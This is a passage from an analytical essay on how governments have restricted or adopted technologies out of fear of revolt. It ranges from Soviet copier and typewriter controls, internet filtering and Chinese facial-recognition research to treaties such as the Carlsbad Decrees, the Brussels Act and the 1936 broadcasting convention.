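In June 1975 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, explained the motive for restricting telephones in a secret letter to the party's Central Committee, which Soldatov and Borogan quote. The letter was about Jews who had applied to emigrate and were calling supporters abroad. Andropov reported that the authorities had cut off more than a hundred telephone customers in 1973 and 1974, and he wanted to stop people from using international lines to send out "biased and slanderous information". He was writing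 to his superiors in private, so he had little reason to disguise his purpose. He was not writing about copiers, but since the KGB feared what dissidents said on the telephone, it probably also feared what they might do with a copier.

### Did people have to register typewriters?

Many accounts of Soviet life describe a rule that the KGB kept a type sample from every typewriter so that it could trace anonymous texts. Soldatov and Borogan write that the KGB required samples "from all typewriters". Cobb Technologies describes a narrower rule, under which offices and shops that sold typewriters had to supply the samples. A Russian reader who wrote to the hobby website denied that owners had to register their typewriters. He said that a KGB man disguised as a technician would come to set up a new typewriter and secretly take a sample.

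None of the three cites a regulation. The wartime licensing system is the nearest thing to a documentary check, and typewriters do not appear among the items that needed a permit, although even rubber stamps and carrier pigeons do. But the ordinary police ran that system in the 1940s, and the KGB could have started its own collection later.

The accounts may also describe different machines. An institution could easily give its security office a typing sample from each of its typewriters. Collecting one from every private owner in a country of more than 200 million people would have been far harder, especially as people sold, borrowed and inherited typewriters. The KGB probably held samples from many office machines, but it is much less likely to have held them from all typewriters. The claim that every citizen had to register a typewriter has the weakest support.

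In Romania, citizens did have to register, and the decree of 1983 was public knowledge before it took effect. A registration rule that covers everyone has to be public so that people can obey it. If Soviet citizens had also had to register for decades, millions would have done so, and there should be notices, forms and receipts. Secret sampling would leave much less evidence. Some people who remember Soviet registration may be thinking of Romania, or of radio sets, which Soviet owners had to register until 1962.

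Many people believed that the KGB had a complete collection, and whether or not it did, the belief could discourage them from typing. Investigators also did not need one to convict someone, because they could search a flat and compare any typewriter they found with the text.

### How samizdat spread without copiers

The controls confined samizdat to typewriters, above all the Erika, an East German model, but did not stop it. Even typed four copies at a time, a text could spread widely. If each of the first four readers made four more copies, there would be 16 new ones, and another round would add 64. *A Chronicle of Current Events*, which reported human rights violations, came out this way from 1968 until the early 1980s.

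Each copy also had many readers. In 1975 Alexander Paritsky, a radar engineer in a town near Kharkiv, received a stack of tissue paper sewn together with coarse thread, containing articles by the Zionist writer Vladimir Jabotinsky. He and his wife had it for one night before it went to the next reader, and by morning they had decided to emigrate to Israel. A book that changes hands every night reaches thirty households in a month, so the number of copies is a poor measure of how many people read samizdat.

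People used office copiers as well. Staff at the newspaper with six Xerox machines got into the locked room after hours to make copies for themselves. The Monitor's writer avoided the official procedure several times by smiling sweetly. The Russian who wrote to the hobby website said that anyone who obeyed all the rules was considered an idiot, and that the women who guarded copiers would look away for a piece of chocolate or a box of cigarettes.

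The University of Toronto's database of samizdat periodicals gives some idea of how common photocopies were. Its category *photocopy of typescript* (Project for the Study of Dissidence and Samizdat, 2024) lists more than 400 copies. This is not a count of illicit photocopying in the Soviet Union, because émigré groups or archives in the West may have made some of the photocopies from smuggled typescripts. The database also covers only periodicals, and only copies that survived. It does show that photocopied samizdat texts were not isolated cases.

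The difference in speed suggests there would have been a great deal more samizdat if copiers had been freely available, though nobody can say how much more. Cobb Technologies, which gives no figures, says that samizdat readers were never more than a small part of the population. But copier controls were only one reason for that. People who passed on forbidden texts could lose their jobs or go to prison, and faster copying would not have made them less afraid. Paritsky got three years in a labour camp in 1981, after a telephone operator testified that she had heard him slander the Soviet system on an international call.

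The controls made copying slow and laborious, which probably kept samizdat within circles of people who knew one another, but a determined group still managed to publish for more than a decade.

### The cost to science and offices

Scientists lost time because of the controls. The Institute of Crystallography displayed new foreign journals every week, and researchers came to read them. To keep an article, they had to photograph it and develop the film, which Fridkin remembered as very slow. For two years they could instead go to his room and get a copy at once, but then the institute destroyed the copying machine. It later got a Western copier but kept it locked up, which infuriated Fridkin.

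Under the controls, offices had to pay someone to sit by the copier, and each request had to wait until one or two managers had read and signed it. Nobody has added up the wages and delays for copiers alone. Siddiqi points to work by the economic historian Mark Harrison on the hidden costs of Soviet secrecy as a whole, which also include clearances, secret archives and much else.

The hobby website also lists the guarded copiers among the many reasons the Soviet economy was so inefficient, but its only evidence is the visitor's story. A country with central planning, chronic shortages and a huge arms industry would have been inefficient even if copiers had been freely available. It is unclear how many copiers Soviet industry could have supplied without the controls. By 1983 it was making several kinds and advertising them. Net-Film's *Copying equipment* (1983), a promotional film, shows a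 portable copier in a suitcase and a machine for copying bound documents without flattening them. The government evidently wanted institutions to have copiers but did not want individuals to use them freely, which is roughly what Acemoglu's model of an elite that monopolises a technology would predict.

The Soviet state made the same choice with international telephone lines, where the harm is easier to see. For the 1980 Moscow Olympics, engineers installed 1,600 automatic lines, which let callers dial abroad without an operator. Early in 1981 the party leadership, acting on a KGB proposal, ordered the number cut to 100. The lines to the United States went from 89 to six. Foreign embassies and Soviet organisations found it almost impossible to dial abroad. Gennady Kudryavtsev, the deputy minister who had built the lines and now had to take them down, blamed "technical problems" and blushed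 when he said it. Within a year he had restored automatic dialling for organisations on an approved list, but everyone else went without it for many years.

Competition with the West gave Soviet leaders a reason to allow some personal computers. In 1982 Ed Fredkin, an American computer scientist, told the Academy of Sciences that the Soviet Union was falling far behind the United States in computing. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy, then persuaded Andropov to let it set up a new section for information technology, and the Academy bought about sixty IBM machines. Andropov, who had worked hard to restrict people's use of the telephone, accepted computers for scientists, but according to Soldatov and Borogan, nobody at the time thought of letting ordinary citizens have them.

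### The end of the controls

The government relaxed censorship before it gave up control of copiers. In March 1988 it lifted bans on 3,500 books, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *The World : Moscow Easing Book Ban*, and in November it stopped jamming foreign radio stations. But when it allowed people to form cooperatives, which were in effect small private businesses, it put the manufacture of duplicating and copying equipment on a list of restricted activities, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity*.

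In 1989 the Interior Ministry announced that it would "relinquish control over the acquisition, storage and operation of copying equipment". The website of Cobb Technologies, a dealer, quotes the announcement and lists among its sources a Los Angeles Times story headed "Soviets Free the Dreaded Photocopier". A dealer's website is a poor authority for the exact terms, but the wording fits the older evidence, because the Interior Ministry ran the ordinary police, who had issued the permits in the 1940s. The ministry could only give up control it still had, so the licensing system seems to have lasted in some form for almost half a century.

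The Moscow journalist Glushchenko (1991) reports in *Soviet press finds 'freedom' difficult* that the last formal censorship ended about a year later. Once Mikhail Gorbachev's government had decided to let people read and print much more, there was little reason to pay someone to watch the copier. Samizdat had not forced the ministry to act by overwhelming its inspectors.

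## Comparisons across countries: who blocks and who adopts

The three famous cases, like Maas's list, are a poor guide to how often frightened rulers suppress a technology, because they leave out rulers who worried about one and adopted it anyway. A list of bans would include Abdülhamid II's ban on telephones but not his use of the telegraph to govern.

Comparisons across countries can correct for this if researchers choose the countries first and then look at what each one did. Motive is harder to establish because nobody records how frightened each government was. Researchers instead use a stand-in, such as whether a country is a democracy or how heavily it censors newspapers. Countries that differ in these ways usually also differ in wealth, education and much else.

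### Railways and factories

Acemoglu and Robinson apply their theory to nineteenth-century Europe. They class the landowners of Britain, and of Germany from the 1850s, as secure, and the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary as less so. In their account, Russia and Austria-Hungary held back railways and factories until the revolution of 1848 changed policy in Austria and defeat in the Crimean War of 1853–56 changed it in Russia.

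The evidence of motive is better here than for Ottoman printing. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", according to a 1943 article by the historian Jerome Blum. Count Kankrin, the Russian finance minister, turned down railway proposals because they would encourage "frequent and useless travel" and feed the restless spirit of the age. Both men were talking specifically about railways. Most of the other evidence is later historians' judgements. Paul Gregory, for example, writes that the Russian state feared factories would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and railways would let those workers move around.

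The evidence that these rulers blocked railways is weaker. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855. It built at least two, a short one from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and the main line to Moscow, which opened in 1851. Nicholas ordered the Moscow line himself, against the advice of most of his ministers, so Kankrin's fears did not stop it. In Austria, the first steam line opened in 1837, two years after Francis died, and the state took over building main lines in 1841, seven years before the 1848 revolution that supposedly changed its policy. Economic historians such as David Good and John Komlos have also argued that Austrian industry was growing steadily well before 1848. If so, there is less backwardness to attribute to the court's fears.

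Germany is also an imperfect contrast. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the historian Clive Trebilcock, who found the Prussian authorities "notably suspicious of the railways at the outset". Prussian landowners also opposed factories in the east because they feared socialism. Until about 1850, Prussia looks much like Austria. Landowners and industrialists then formed an alliance against peasants and workers, and the later imperial constitution gave Prussia enough votes in the upper house to block laws its conservatives disliked. The landowners may have become secure partly because they had allied with industrialists, which reverses cause and effect in the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that they would need a theory of how such coalitions form.

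The countries also differed in other ways. Russian and Austrian landowners lived off serf labour, and their workers had little schooling. Many British aristocrats had money in trade as well as land. Acemoglu and Robinson treat all of these as reasons to resist or accept industry, but there are too few countries to tell which mattered most.

The comparison somewhat supports the idea that foreign threats overcome a ruler's fear of change. After the Crimean War, Alexander II freed the serfs and started a large railway programme. The court's earlier fears turned out to be reasonable, but only half a century later, when the new industrial workers went on strike in 1902–03 and joined the revolution of 1905.

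China does not fit so well. Acemoglu and Robinson say its defeat by Britain in the Opium War, which ended in 1842, helped frighten Japan's elites into industrialising. But they also say that China's own regime confined foreign businesses to certain ports, kept foreigners out of mining and railway building, and remained the main obstacle to new technology until 1895. Japan changed much faster, though it had only watched the war. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that China's rulers were unusually insecure because they were Manchu conquerors governing a Han Chinese population. If so, rulers can fear their subjects too much to adopt new technology, even when a foreign enemy threatens them.

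### The internet under authoritarian rule

The internet allows a much larger comparison, because it reached nearly every country within a few years and governments could see early on that people might use it against them. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, collected figures for about 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. She measured how many people per 10,000 had access to the internet and how many connected computers, or hosts, there were. In 2000, 12 per cent of people in the average democracy were online, against 2 per cent in the average autocracy. Some of this gap arises because democracies are richer, but it remains when she compares countries of similar income:

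| Income group, 2000 | Online in democracies | Online in autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 6% | 2% |
| High | nearly 30% | 17% |

Milner then compared each country with itself over time, in samples of 137 to 170 countries, controlling for income, population and urbanisation. A one-point rise on a scale from −10 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) was associated with about 3 per cent more users. If that increase compounds across the whole scale, a full democracy would have about 80 per cent more users than an otherwise similar complete autocracy.

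She argues that autocrats slow the spread of the internet because it gives their opponents uncensored information and a way to organise. Her regressions do not test this directly, since they measure the type of government and the number of users but not what each government feared or forbade. Autocracies could also lag because, as she notes, private companies are less willing to invest in networks where the government cannot credibly promise not to interfere.

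In *Empowering activists or autocrats?* (2015), Rød and Weidmann studied 81 autocracies from 1993 to 2010. They used press censorship as a sign of how much a government worried about public opinion. Governments that censored more expanded internet access faster, the opposite of what we would expect if worried governments kept the internet out. A country that scored ten points higher on a 100-point censorship index had about a third of a percentage point more of its population online a year later, after allowing for income, trade, civil war and other differences. That difference is small, but on average only about 5 per cent of people in these countries were online over the period.

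The two findings are compatible. Milner compares autocracies with democracies, whereas Rød and Weidmann compare autocracies with one another and with their own past. The average autocracy can lag behind the average democracy in internet use even if internet use grows fastest in the autocracies that censor most. The studies also cover different years. Milner's data end in 2001, when many governments were still working out how to control the internet. By 2010 about 20 per cent of people in autocracies were online.

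Rød and Weidmann conclude that governments that censored expanded the internet to shape opinion and find dissidents. They checked whether internet growth led to more censorship instead, and found no sign that it did. But a well-organised government may be better at both controlling newspapers and laying cables, and their controls for wealth only partly account for this. The result is therefore stronger evidence that rulers' fear of losing power did not stop adoption than that it caused adoption.

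### Keeping the internet and filtering it

Saudi Arabia adopted the internet but kept most politics off it. The government delayed public access until the late 1990s, when it had filters ready, and sent all foreign traffic through a single gateway. Anyone who tried to open a forbidden site saw a notice that it was blocked, which also served as a warning that somebody might be watching. Some 15 million Saudis eventually went online, and Rød and Weidmann report no significant threat to the regime. In 2010, an average of 45 per cent of people in the remaining ruling monarchies were online, more than twice the figure for autocracies in general.

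Milner also describes cruder methods. Cuba gave access mainly to a few public institutions. Jordan kept prices high through taxes and a telephone monopoly, so fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. Limiting who can use the internet in these ways sacrifices much of its economic value. Filtering sacrifices far less because it restricts only what people can do online. Researchers who tested about 200,000 websites from inside China in the early 2000s found nearly 19,000 blocked, so Chinese businesses and students could still open about nine in ten of the sites tested.

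The OpenNet Initiative, a group of academic researchers, examined 34 autocracies and found political or social censorship of the internet in 28. It looked mainly at countries where it expected to learn something about filtering, so the share of all autocracies that censored the internet may have been lower.

It is less clear how well filtering protected rulers. Rød and Weidmann found no effect of internet use on moves towards democracy. *Illusion of control*, a study of 21 authoritarian regimes between 2010 and 2015, found that people who used the internet were more hostile to their governments, and that strict internet controls did not weaken this link. People who were already critical may have gone online more. Both results can be true, because many people who dislike a government never get the chance to remove it. The study also includes interviews with activists, protesters and journalists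 in Malaysia, where the internet gave other voices a platform under a coalition that had governed since 1957. That coalition lost power in an election in 2018, whereas Saudi Arabia has no election that could remove its rulers.

### Facial recognition in China

A filter protects a government from a technology that its opponents also use, whereas facial recognition mainly helps whoever has the cameras and photographs, in China usually the police. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether Chinese local governments bought facial recognition to control unrest, whether it worked, and how it affected the companies that sold it. The results concern 2010s AI software that matched faces to records, not the language models and agents that came later.

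They combined three sets of records. The first was a database of news reports, from which they took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The second was a finance ministry database of nearly three million government contracts, which included 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security bodies. The third was the official register of new software, which showed what 7,837 facial-recognition companies had released.

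Police bought more facial recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that bought the software later hired fewer officers and placed a larger share of them in desk jobs.

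A booming city might have both more protests and more money for police software. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest, and looked only at the part of unrest that the weather explained. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can prevent a protest in a particular city, but it has little to do with that city's longer-term prospects. With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on police purchases was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

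Whether the software reduced unrest was harder to establish. Police bought it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest where police already owned more facial recognition, and found that it did. A one-standard-deviation increase in the software reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a similar increase in software and cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, nor did facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services. The estimate for software alone is fairly imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it passes only a weak test of statistical significance.

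The companies also benefited. In the two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers. These companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, though the whole dataset contains only 176 export deals. Government contracts gave them income and large amounts of data that they could use in other products. Chinese officials may therefore have gained both control and more innovation from the same purchase, without the trade-off between income and power in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

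Beraja and colleagues infer political motive from timing. They call a contract politically motivated if a security body signed it after a quarter with unusually high unrest, and they acknowledge that they cannot observe the motive itself. Police also use facial recognition against ordinary crime, but a purchase that follows a protest, by an agency responsible for stopping protests, is better evidence of what a government wanted than its regime type or press laws. Beraja and colleagues also warn against reading too much into their results, since they do not think that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry grew mainly out of repression.

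### Later evidence on surveillance and protest

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for a conference in August 2026, tested the effect on protest with about fifteen times as many events. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images, and linked the cameras to 136,330 protests and to cities' purchases of facial recognition. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras without facial recognition had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city, but they suppressed protest within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places. Some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

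This agrees with the earlier study on the difference between cameras and identification. The paper suggests that visible cameras make people careful about where they gather, while facial recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. But the city-level result is only a correlation, and cities that buy a lot of facial recognition may also repress protest in other ways.

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and elsewhere are more doubtful. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising while surveillance has expanded. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and ended with open criticism of the national leadership. People still protest over unpaid wages, demolished homes and polluted water despite the surveillance.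 China also had neighbourhood committees and local informants long before it had AI, so it is hard to say how much of its control comes from AI.

Rising protest is consistent with the weather-based estimates. If grievances grew quickly, protests could increase and still be fewer than they would have been without facial recognition, as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge. But their evidence counts against any claim that surveillance has made the Chinese government safe. They think AI may matter more in countries that are only now becoming authoritarian. These countries can buy a ready-made system instead of spending decades building a network of informants.

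Many governments are buying AI surveillance systems. According to a report cited by Schneier (2025) in *Chinese Surveillance and AI*, China is the largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, and the Communist Party's own use of AI grew rapidly between 2023 and 2025. Police in Moscow have used a system that lets metro passengers pay with their faces as a way to identify people who had joined earlier protests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism*. The paper it reports on, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), stresses that the market for such systems extends beyond autocracies.

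### How often fear leads to a ban

None of these studies takes a list of rulers who feared a technology and records what each one did, so we can't say what share of them banned it. The evidence does suggest that lasting bans are again the rarest outcome. Francis I's refusal of steam railways ended soon after his death, and Nicholas I built railways despite his finance minister's fears. Even North Korea, which keeps almost everyone off the global internet, gives selected officials access and runs a domestic network for others.

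Selective restriction is much more common than outright rejection. Milner cites a count of 45 countries that restricted internet access in 2000, and few of them tried to do without it altogether. Governments can also go from restricting a technology to using it as a tool of rule, as when one that filters the internet starts using it to identify critics. Police had facial recognition almost from the start. Laursen notes in *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation* that when China later introduced rules on its use, security forces did not need permission to identify people with it.

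The Saudi government waited for its filters, which fits the models' prediction that a ruler will block a technology completely only if he has no practical way to control its use.

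## Treaties between rulers who feared revolt

When a government restricts a technology on its own, its subjects can still get banned products from neighbouring countries, as European rulers found with printing. Neighbouring rulers who all fear revolt could prevent this by agreeing on common rules, but they have seldom done so. The clearest example of such an agreement is the one German governments made about the press in 1819.

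### The Carlsbad Decrees

Germany was then a confederation of 39 sovereign states, nearly all monarchies. They shared a language, so a newspaper in one state had readers in the others. A prince therefore gained little by censoring his own press if his neighbours did not censor theirs. In March 1819 a student named Karl Ludwig Sand murdered the playwright August von Kotzebue, who had a reputation for ridiculing the nationalist student fraternities. Metternich, the Austrian foreign minister, used the murder to press the other governments into acting, according to Milestone Documents' *Carlsbad Decrees*.

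Ministers from ten or eleven states (accounts differ) met that August in Carlsbad, a spa town in Bohemia. Over twenty-three meetings they agreed unanimously that they had to suppress revolutionary activity. They could not agree on constitutional questions, as Milestone Documents notes, so their decrees deal only with suppression. The Federal Assembly, where every member state had an envoy, adopted the decrees on 20 September, which made them binding also on the many states that had sent nobody to Carlsbad.

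One decree let governments intervene in universities. *To What Extent Did the Carlsbad Decrees Impact the Public Sphere* (Fricker, 2023) describes this as a form of censorship similar to that of the press law. Another decree set up a commission in Mainz to investigate revolutionary plots. The press law went furthest in binding the states to one another. It required official approval before anyone printed a newspaper, a periodical or any other work of up to 20 sheets (*Carlsbad Decrees*, German History in Documents and Images), which was about 320 pages at the usual 16 pages per sheet (*Carlsbad Decrees*, encyclopedia article). Each state could handle longer works under its own laws.

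The law gave no reason for the threshold, but the ministers probably cared most about what ordinary people would read. Pamphlets and newspapers were cheap and quick to produce, whereas a 400-page treatise was expensive and had fewer readers. While the law was in force, no state could adopt the milder system of letting authors print shorter works freely and relying on prosecution afterwards.

Every government chose its own methods of censorship but had to report them to the Federal Assembly within two months. It was answerable to the other states and to the Confederation for any publication it allowed that injured their dignity or security or attacked their constitutions. A government with a complaint had to try diplomacy before going to the Assembly, which then had to investigate. The Assembly could also suppress a publication on its own initiative, without appeal, and the local government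 had to carry out the order. The editor of a suppressed periodical could not edit a similar one anywhere in Germany for five years.

The Provisional Execution Order, passed with the other decrees, let the Confederation act against a state that failed to suppress revolutionary activity within its borders. This left states little freedom. In 1831 the parliament of Baden, in the south-west, passed a law that abolished most prior censorship. In July 1832 the Federal Assembly declared the law incompatible with federal rules, and the grand duke withdrew it the same month.

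The motive of keeping power is easier to establish here than for most domestic restrictions, because the governments wrote into the press law that they were guaranteeing "the moral and political invulnerability of the whole and of all members". They had little temptation to cheat, since a prince who censored his own newspapers was protecting himself as well as his neighbours. Cheating was also easy to detect, because anyone could buy a newspaper and see what the censor had passed. If a small state such as Baden wanted to leave its press uncensored, Austria and Prussia were strong enough to make it comply.

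Writers found ways round the rules. In 1843 the poet Georg Herwegh published *Twenty-one Sheets from Switzerland*, a collection of radical essays, in Switzerland. The title referred to the book's length, which was one sheet too long for prior censorship, but governments banned it anyway. The encyclopedia article describes the immediate effect of the decrees as stifling liberal political expression, but the decrees did not prevent revolts in Saxony, Brunswick and Hesse in 1830.

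The press law was supposed to last five years. In 1824 the Assembly renewed it with no time limit, and it stayed in force until revolution spread from Paris in early 1848. On 3 March the Assembly allowed each state to abolish censorship, and ten days later Metternich resigned and fled. In April the Assembly repealed the decrees. The agreement had held for 28 years and ended because all the governments were losing control at once, rather than because one of them had broken it. Most of the princes were back in command by the end of 1849. In 1854 they agreed on new federal press rules, which relied on licences, deposits and prosecution instead of approval before printing.

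### Modern rifles in Africa

The German princes' subjects read the same newspapers, so censorship in one state depended on censorship in the others. Colonial powers in Africa had a similar problem with guns, since a rifle sold in one colony could reach rebels in the next. Some had made two-party agreements to prevent this. In the Sand River Convention of 1852, for example, Britain agreed not to sell arms to Africans near the new Boer republic across the Vaal river, though the Boers could still buy ammunition in British colonies.

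Seventeen governments signed a much wider agreement, the Brussels Act, on 2 July 1890. The official text, in the U.S. government's *General Act—Slave Trade*, lists the main colonial powers and several governments that had no African colonies, including the United States, Russia and Persia. The sultan of Zanzibar was also a party, and his delegates, Sir John Kirk and William Goehring, also represented Britain and Germany respectively.

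Most of the Act dealt with the slave trade, which the parties also cited to justify the articles on firearms. In Article VIII they declared that guns played a "pernicious and preponderating part" in slave trading and in wars between African peoples, and that they could not preserve the African population without restricting the gun trade. They therefore prohibited imports of firearms, especially rifles, into a zone between the 20th parallel north and the 22nd parallel south. The zone ran from the Atlantic to the Indian Ocean and included islands up to 100 nautical miles offshore.

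The detailed rules amounted to a selective restriction:

| Who wanted guns | What the Act allowed in the zone |
|---|---|
| Colonial governments | Any weapons for their own forces and defence |
| Travellers and trusted individuals | Modern weapons, with a permit for up to five years and a stamp on each gun |
| Buyers in the ordinary trade | Unrifled flintlocks and common gunpowder only |
| Buyers where the slave trade continued | Nothing |

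Importers had to store their guns in a public warehouse at their own expense and needed the government's permission to take any out. Anyone who withdrew flintlocks or powder for sale had to report every six months where the goods had gone. The parties promised to punish offenders and to tell one another about the traffic and the permits they issued. But each government policed only its own territory, and the Act set up no body that could overrule a lax government, as the Federal Assembly had overruled Baden.

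The private motives differed from the public one. According to *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa* (1971), which draws on British, French and Belgian archives, Germany mainly wanted to keep arms from rebels in its East African protectorate, where a serious revolt had broken out on the coast in 1888. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, wanted to stop Arabs in East Africa from arming against Europeans. He also seems to have thought that restricting guns would leave Africans defenceless against slave raiders and concession hunters, which is nearly the opposite of the view his government endorsed in Article VIII.

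The two aims overlapped, because some of the Arab traders who might fight Europeans also dealt in slaves. Campaigners against slavery sincerely believed that the arms traffic kept the raiders in business. But the Act's rules suggest that slavery was not the only concern. A raider could terrorise a village with an old musket, so a government concerned only with slavery had reason to ban flintlocks where the raiding took place, which the Act did. The Act also banned rifles across nearly all of tropical Africa, which made more sense as a precaution against people who might fight colonial troops. Another clause also suggests a fear of revolt. A power that held the coast normally had to let arms through to another power's inland territory, but it could stop modern ones if unrest inland gave it reason to fear for "its own safety".

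*Zoning Control* (2022), a legal history of the Act, interprets the whole system of zones as a way for European states to extend colonial rule under cover of humanitarian ideals. That fits what is known about Germany and Britain, but it is less obviously true of the governments that also signed the Act and had no African subjects to fear.

Suppliers had strong reasons to keep selling. Around 1890, European armies were switching to magazine rifles and selling off their older rifles cheaply, and growing numbers of these reached Africa. Gunmakers in Liège, Belgium, had 300,000 to 400,000 guns in stock that they described as shoddy and could sell only in Africa, at five or six francs each. Germany and Britain accused each other of letting arms into each other's colonies, and Germany repeated the complaint at the Brussels conference. Unlike a German prince who relaxed his censorship, a colonial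 governor who let dealers sell rifles across the border could collect the duty while his neighbour dealt with the rebels.

The Act could also be enforced only where colonial powers had control. In June 1894 a member of parliament asked how Britain would enforce it in places such as Kikuyu country, which lay outside its formal protectorates. The reply in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, was that parties to the Act could prevent the traffic wherever they were able to exercise power. In 1896 an Ethiopian army destroyed an Italian one at Adwa, well inside the zone. Many of the Ethiopian soldiers had modern rifles. Emperor Menelik II had bought rifles through French traders on the Red Sea coast and, earlier, from Italy itself.

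Smuggling across the Red Sea filled three volumes of British correspondence in the early 1900s. Qatar Digital Library's *File 869/1904 Pt 1 'Arms Traffic'* includes France's reply to British and Italian complaints, which said that officials were already carrying out French decrees against smuggling scrupulously and that new ones were unnecessary. According to the library's description of the file, British officials took a statement from an Arab boat captain in Aden and collected intelligence from a Reuters agent. In *File 869/1904 Pt 2 'Arms Traffic'*, also in Qatar Digital Library, an official reports a rumour that a "highly polished French gentleman" named Grandjean had an interest in both the arms trade and the slave trade. These are one rival's suspicions about another, but the amount of correspondence is good evidence that the British did not think the Act was working in the Red Sea.

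The Act may have worked better inland, where traders had to pass through ports and stations that Europeans held. When people in German East Africa rose in the Maji Maji rebellion of 1905–07, most had spears, bows or old muzzle-loaders. But many Africans could not have afforded modern rifles even in an open market, which is why the trade in cheap guns was so large. We therefore can't credit the Act with all of the difference.

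The arms articles were to run for twelve years and then continue two years at a time unless a party objected. They lasted until the First World War, which left Europe with millions of spare rifles. In 1919 the victorious powers signed a new convention at Saint-Germain. According to a paper put before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, it revised the 1890 rules for Africa, extended them to parts of Asia, and for the first time also regulated the export of weapons of war in general. The general export rules made it far more ambitious, because they would have restricted exporters' sales to all buyers. The United States refused to ratify it, and the other large producers would not accept limits that American firms escaped. A further convention of 1925 never came into force.

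### Radio across borders

Foreign radio broadcasts could reach a ruler's subjects without passing through a port or a censor. In September 1936, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva, 28 governments signed the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, which the League published in 1937. In Article 1, they promised to stop any broadcast from their territory that would incite people to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of another party. They also promised not to incite war or broadcast statements they knew, or ought to have known, to be false.

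Article 1 of the treaty protected each government against its own population as well as against foreign armies, though the stated motive was peace and much of the text concerns war and false news. Spain made the domestic purpose explicit when it signed. Its government, two months into a civil war, reserved the right to use "all possible means" to stop propaganda that threatened internal order if the treaty's procedure did not end it at once. Britain also had an empire to protect, and in July 1939 it extended the treaty to dozens of colonies and territories, including Palestine, where an Italian station had been broadcasting anti-British propaganda in Arabic.

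The countries that worried Britain most stayed out of the treaty. Germany and Japan, which had left the League, did not sign. Italy's delegates took a prominent part in the discussions, but their government withdrew them shortly before the signing, and Hungary also withheld its signature, according to *Influence of Radio* (1936) in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald. The United States did not sign either. The Soviet Union signed with reservations but had not ratified the treaty by May 1938, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, 1938).

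The treaty came into force on 2 April 1938. The United Nations, which now keeps the treaty's records, lists about twenty states that had ratified it by the outbreak of war, including Britain, France, India, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries. Thirteen signatories never ratified it.

Disputes could go to arbitration or to the international court in The Hague, but a court case takes months, too slow to prevent the damage a broadcast can do in an evening. Several governments wanted a faster remedy. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect whatever right a state had to jam improper broadcasts, and the Soviet Union claimed a right to retaliate while a dispute was pending. Any party could leave the treaty with a year's notice.

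Viscount Cranborne, a British minister, told Parliament that the treaty's main promises applied only between its parties (Hansard, 1937). Britain could still broadcast propaganda in foreign languages to other countries, as long as its factual claims were true. The BBC began an Arabic service in January 1938 and broadcasts in German that September.

During the war, each side tried to turn the other's population against its government. From 1940, a German station broadcast to Britain while posing as a group of British dissidents. Germany had made it a crime to listen to foreign stations and could execute people who passed on what they heard. The treaty did not bind Britain and Germany toward each other, because Germany had never joined. Britain and France were both parties, but after the French government at Vichy made terms with Germany in 1940, the BBC broadcast to the French in support of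 resistance. Whether this broke the treaty depends on whether Vichy or the Free French in London counted as France. Either way, British officials were not going to stop the broadcasts because of a promise about internal order.

The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1982, with effect from February 1983, and East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Afghanistan and Mongolia joined over the next two and a half years. Over roughly the same period, the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said its 1982 broadcasting law was incompatible with the treaty. The communist governments had the most to gain from a rule against incitement, because their citizens listened to Western stations. But they refused to let a court decide disputes without their consent, and most reserved the right to protect their interests by other measures, so they seem to have wanted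 the principle on record more than a procedure that could bind them. The United States, which paid for the stations they disliked most, was still not a party.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

An agreement to deny a technology to others can last much longer when the strongest states enforce it. The United States and the Soviet Union began drafting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1960s, though Ireland and others had called for such a treaty since the 1950s (Gibbons 2021). States that already had nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them. All other parties promised never to seek them and to accept safeguards, including inspections of their nuclear facilities, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

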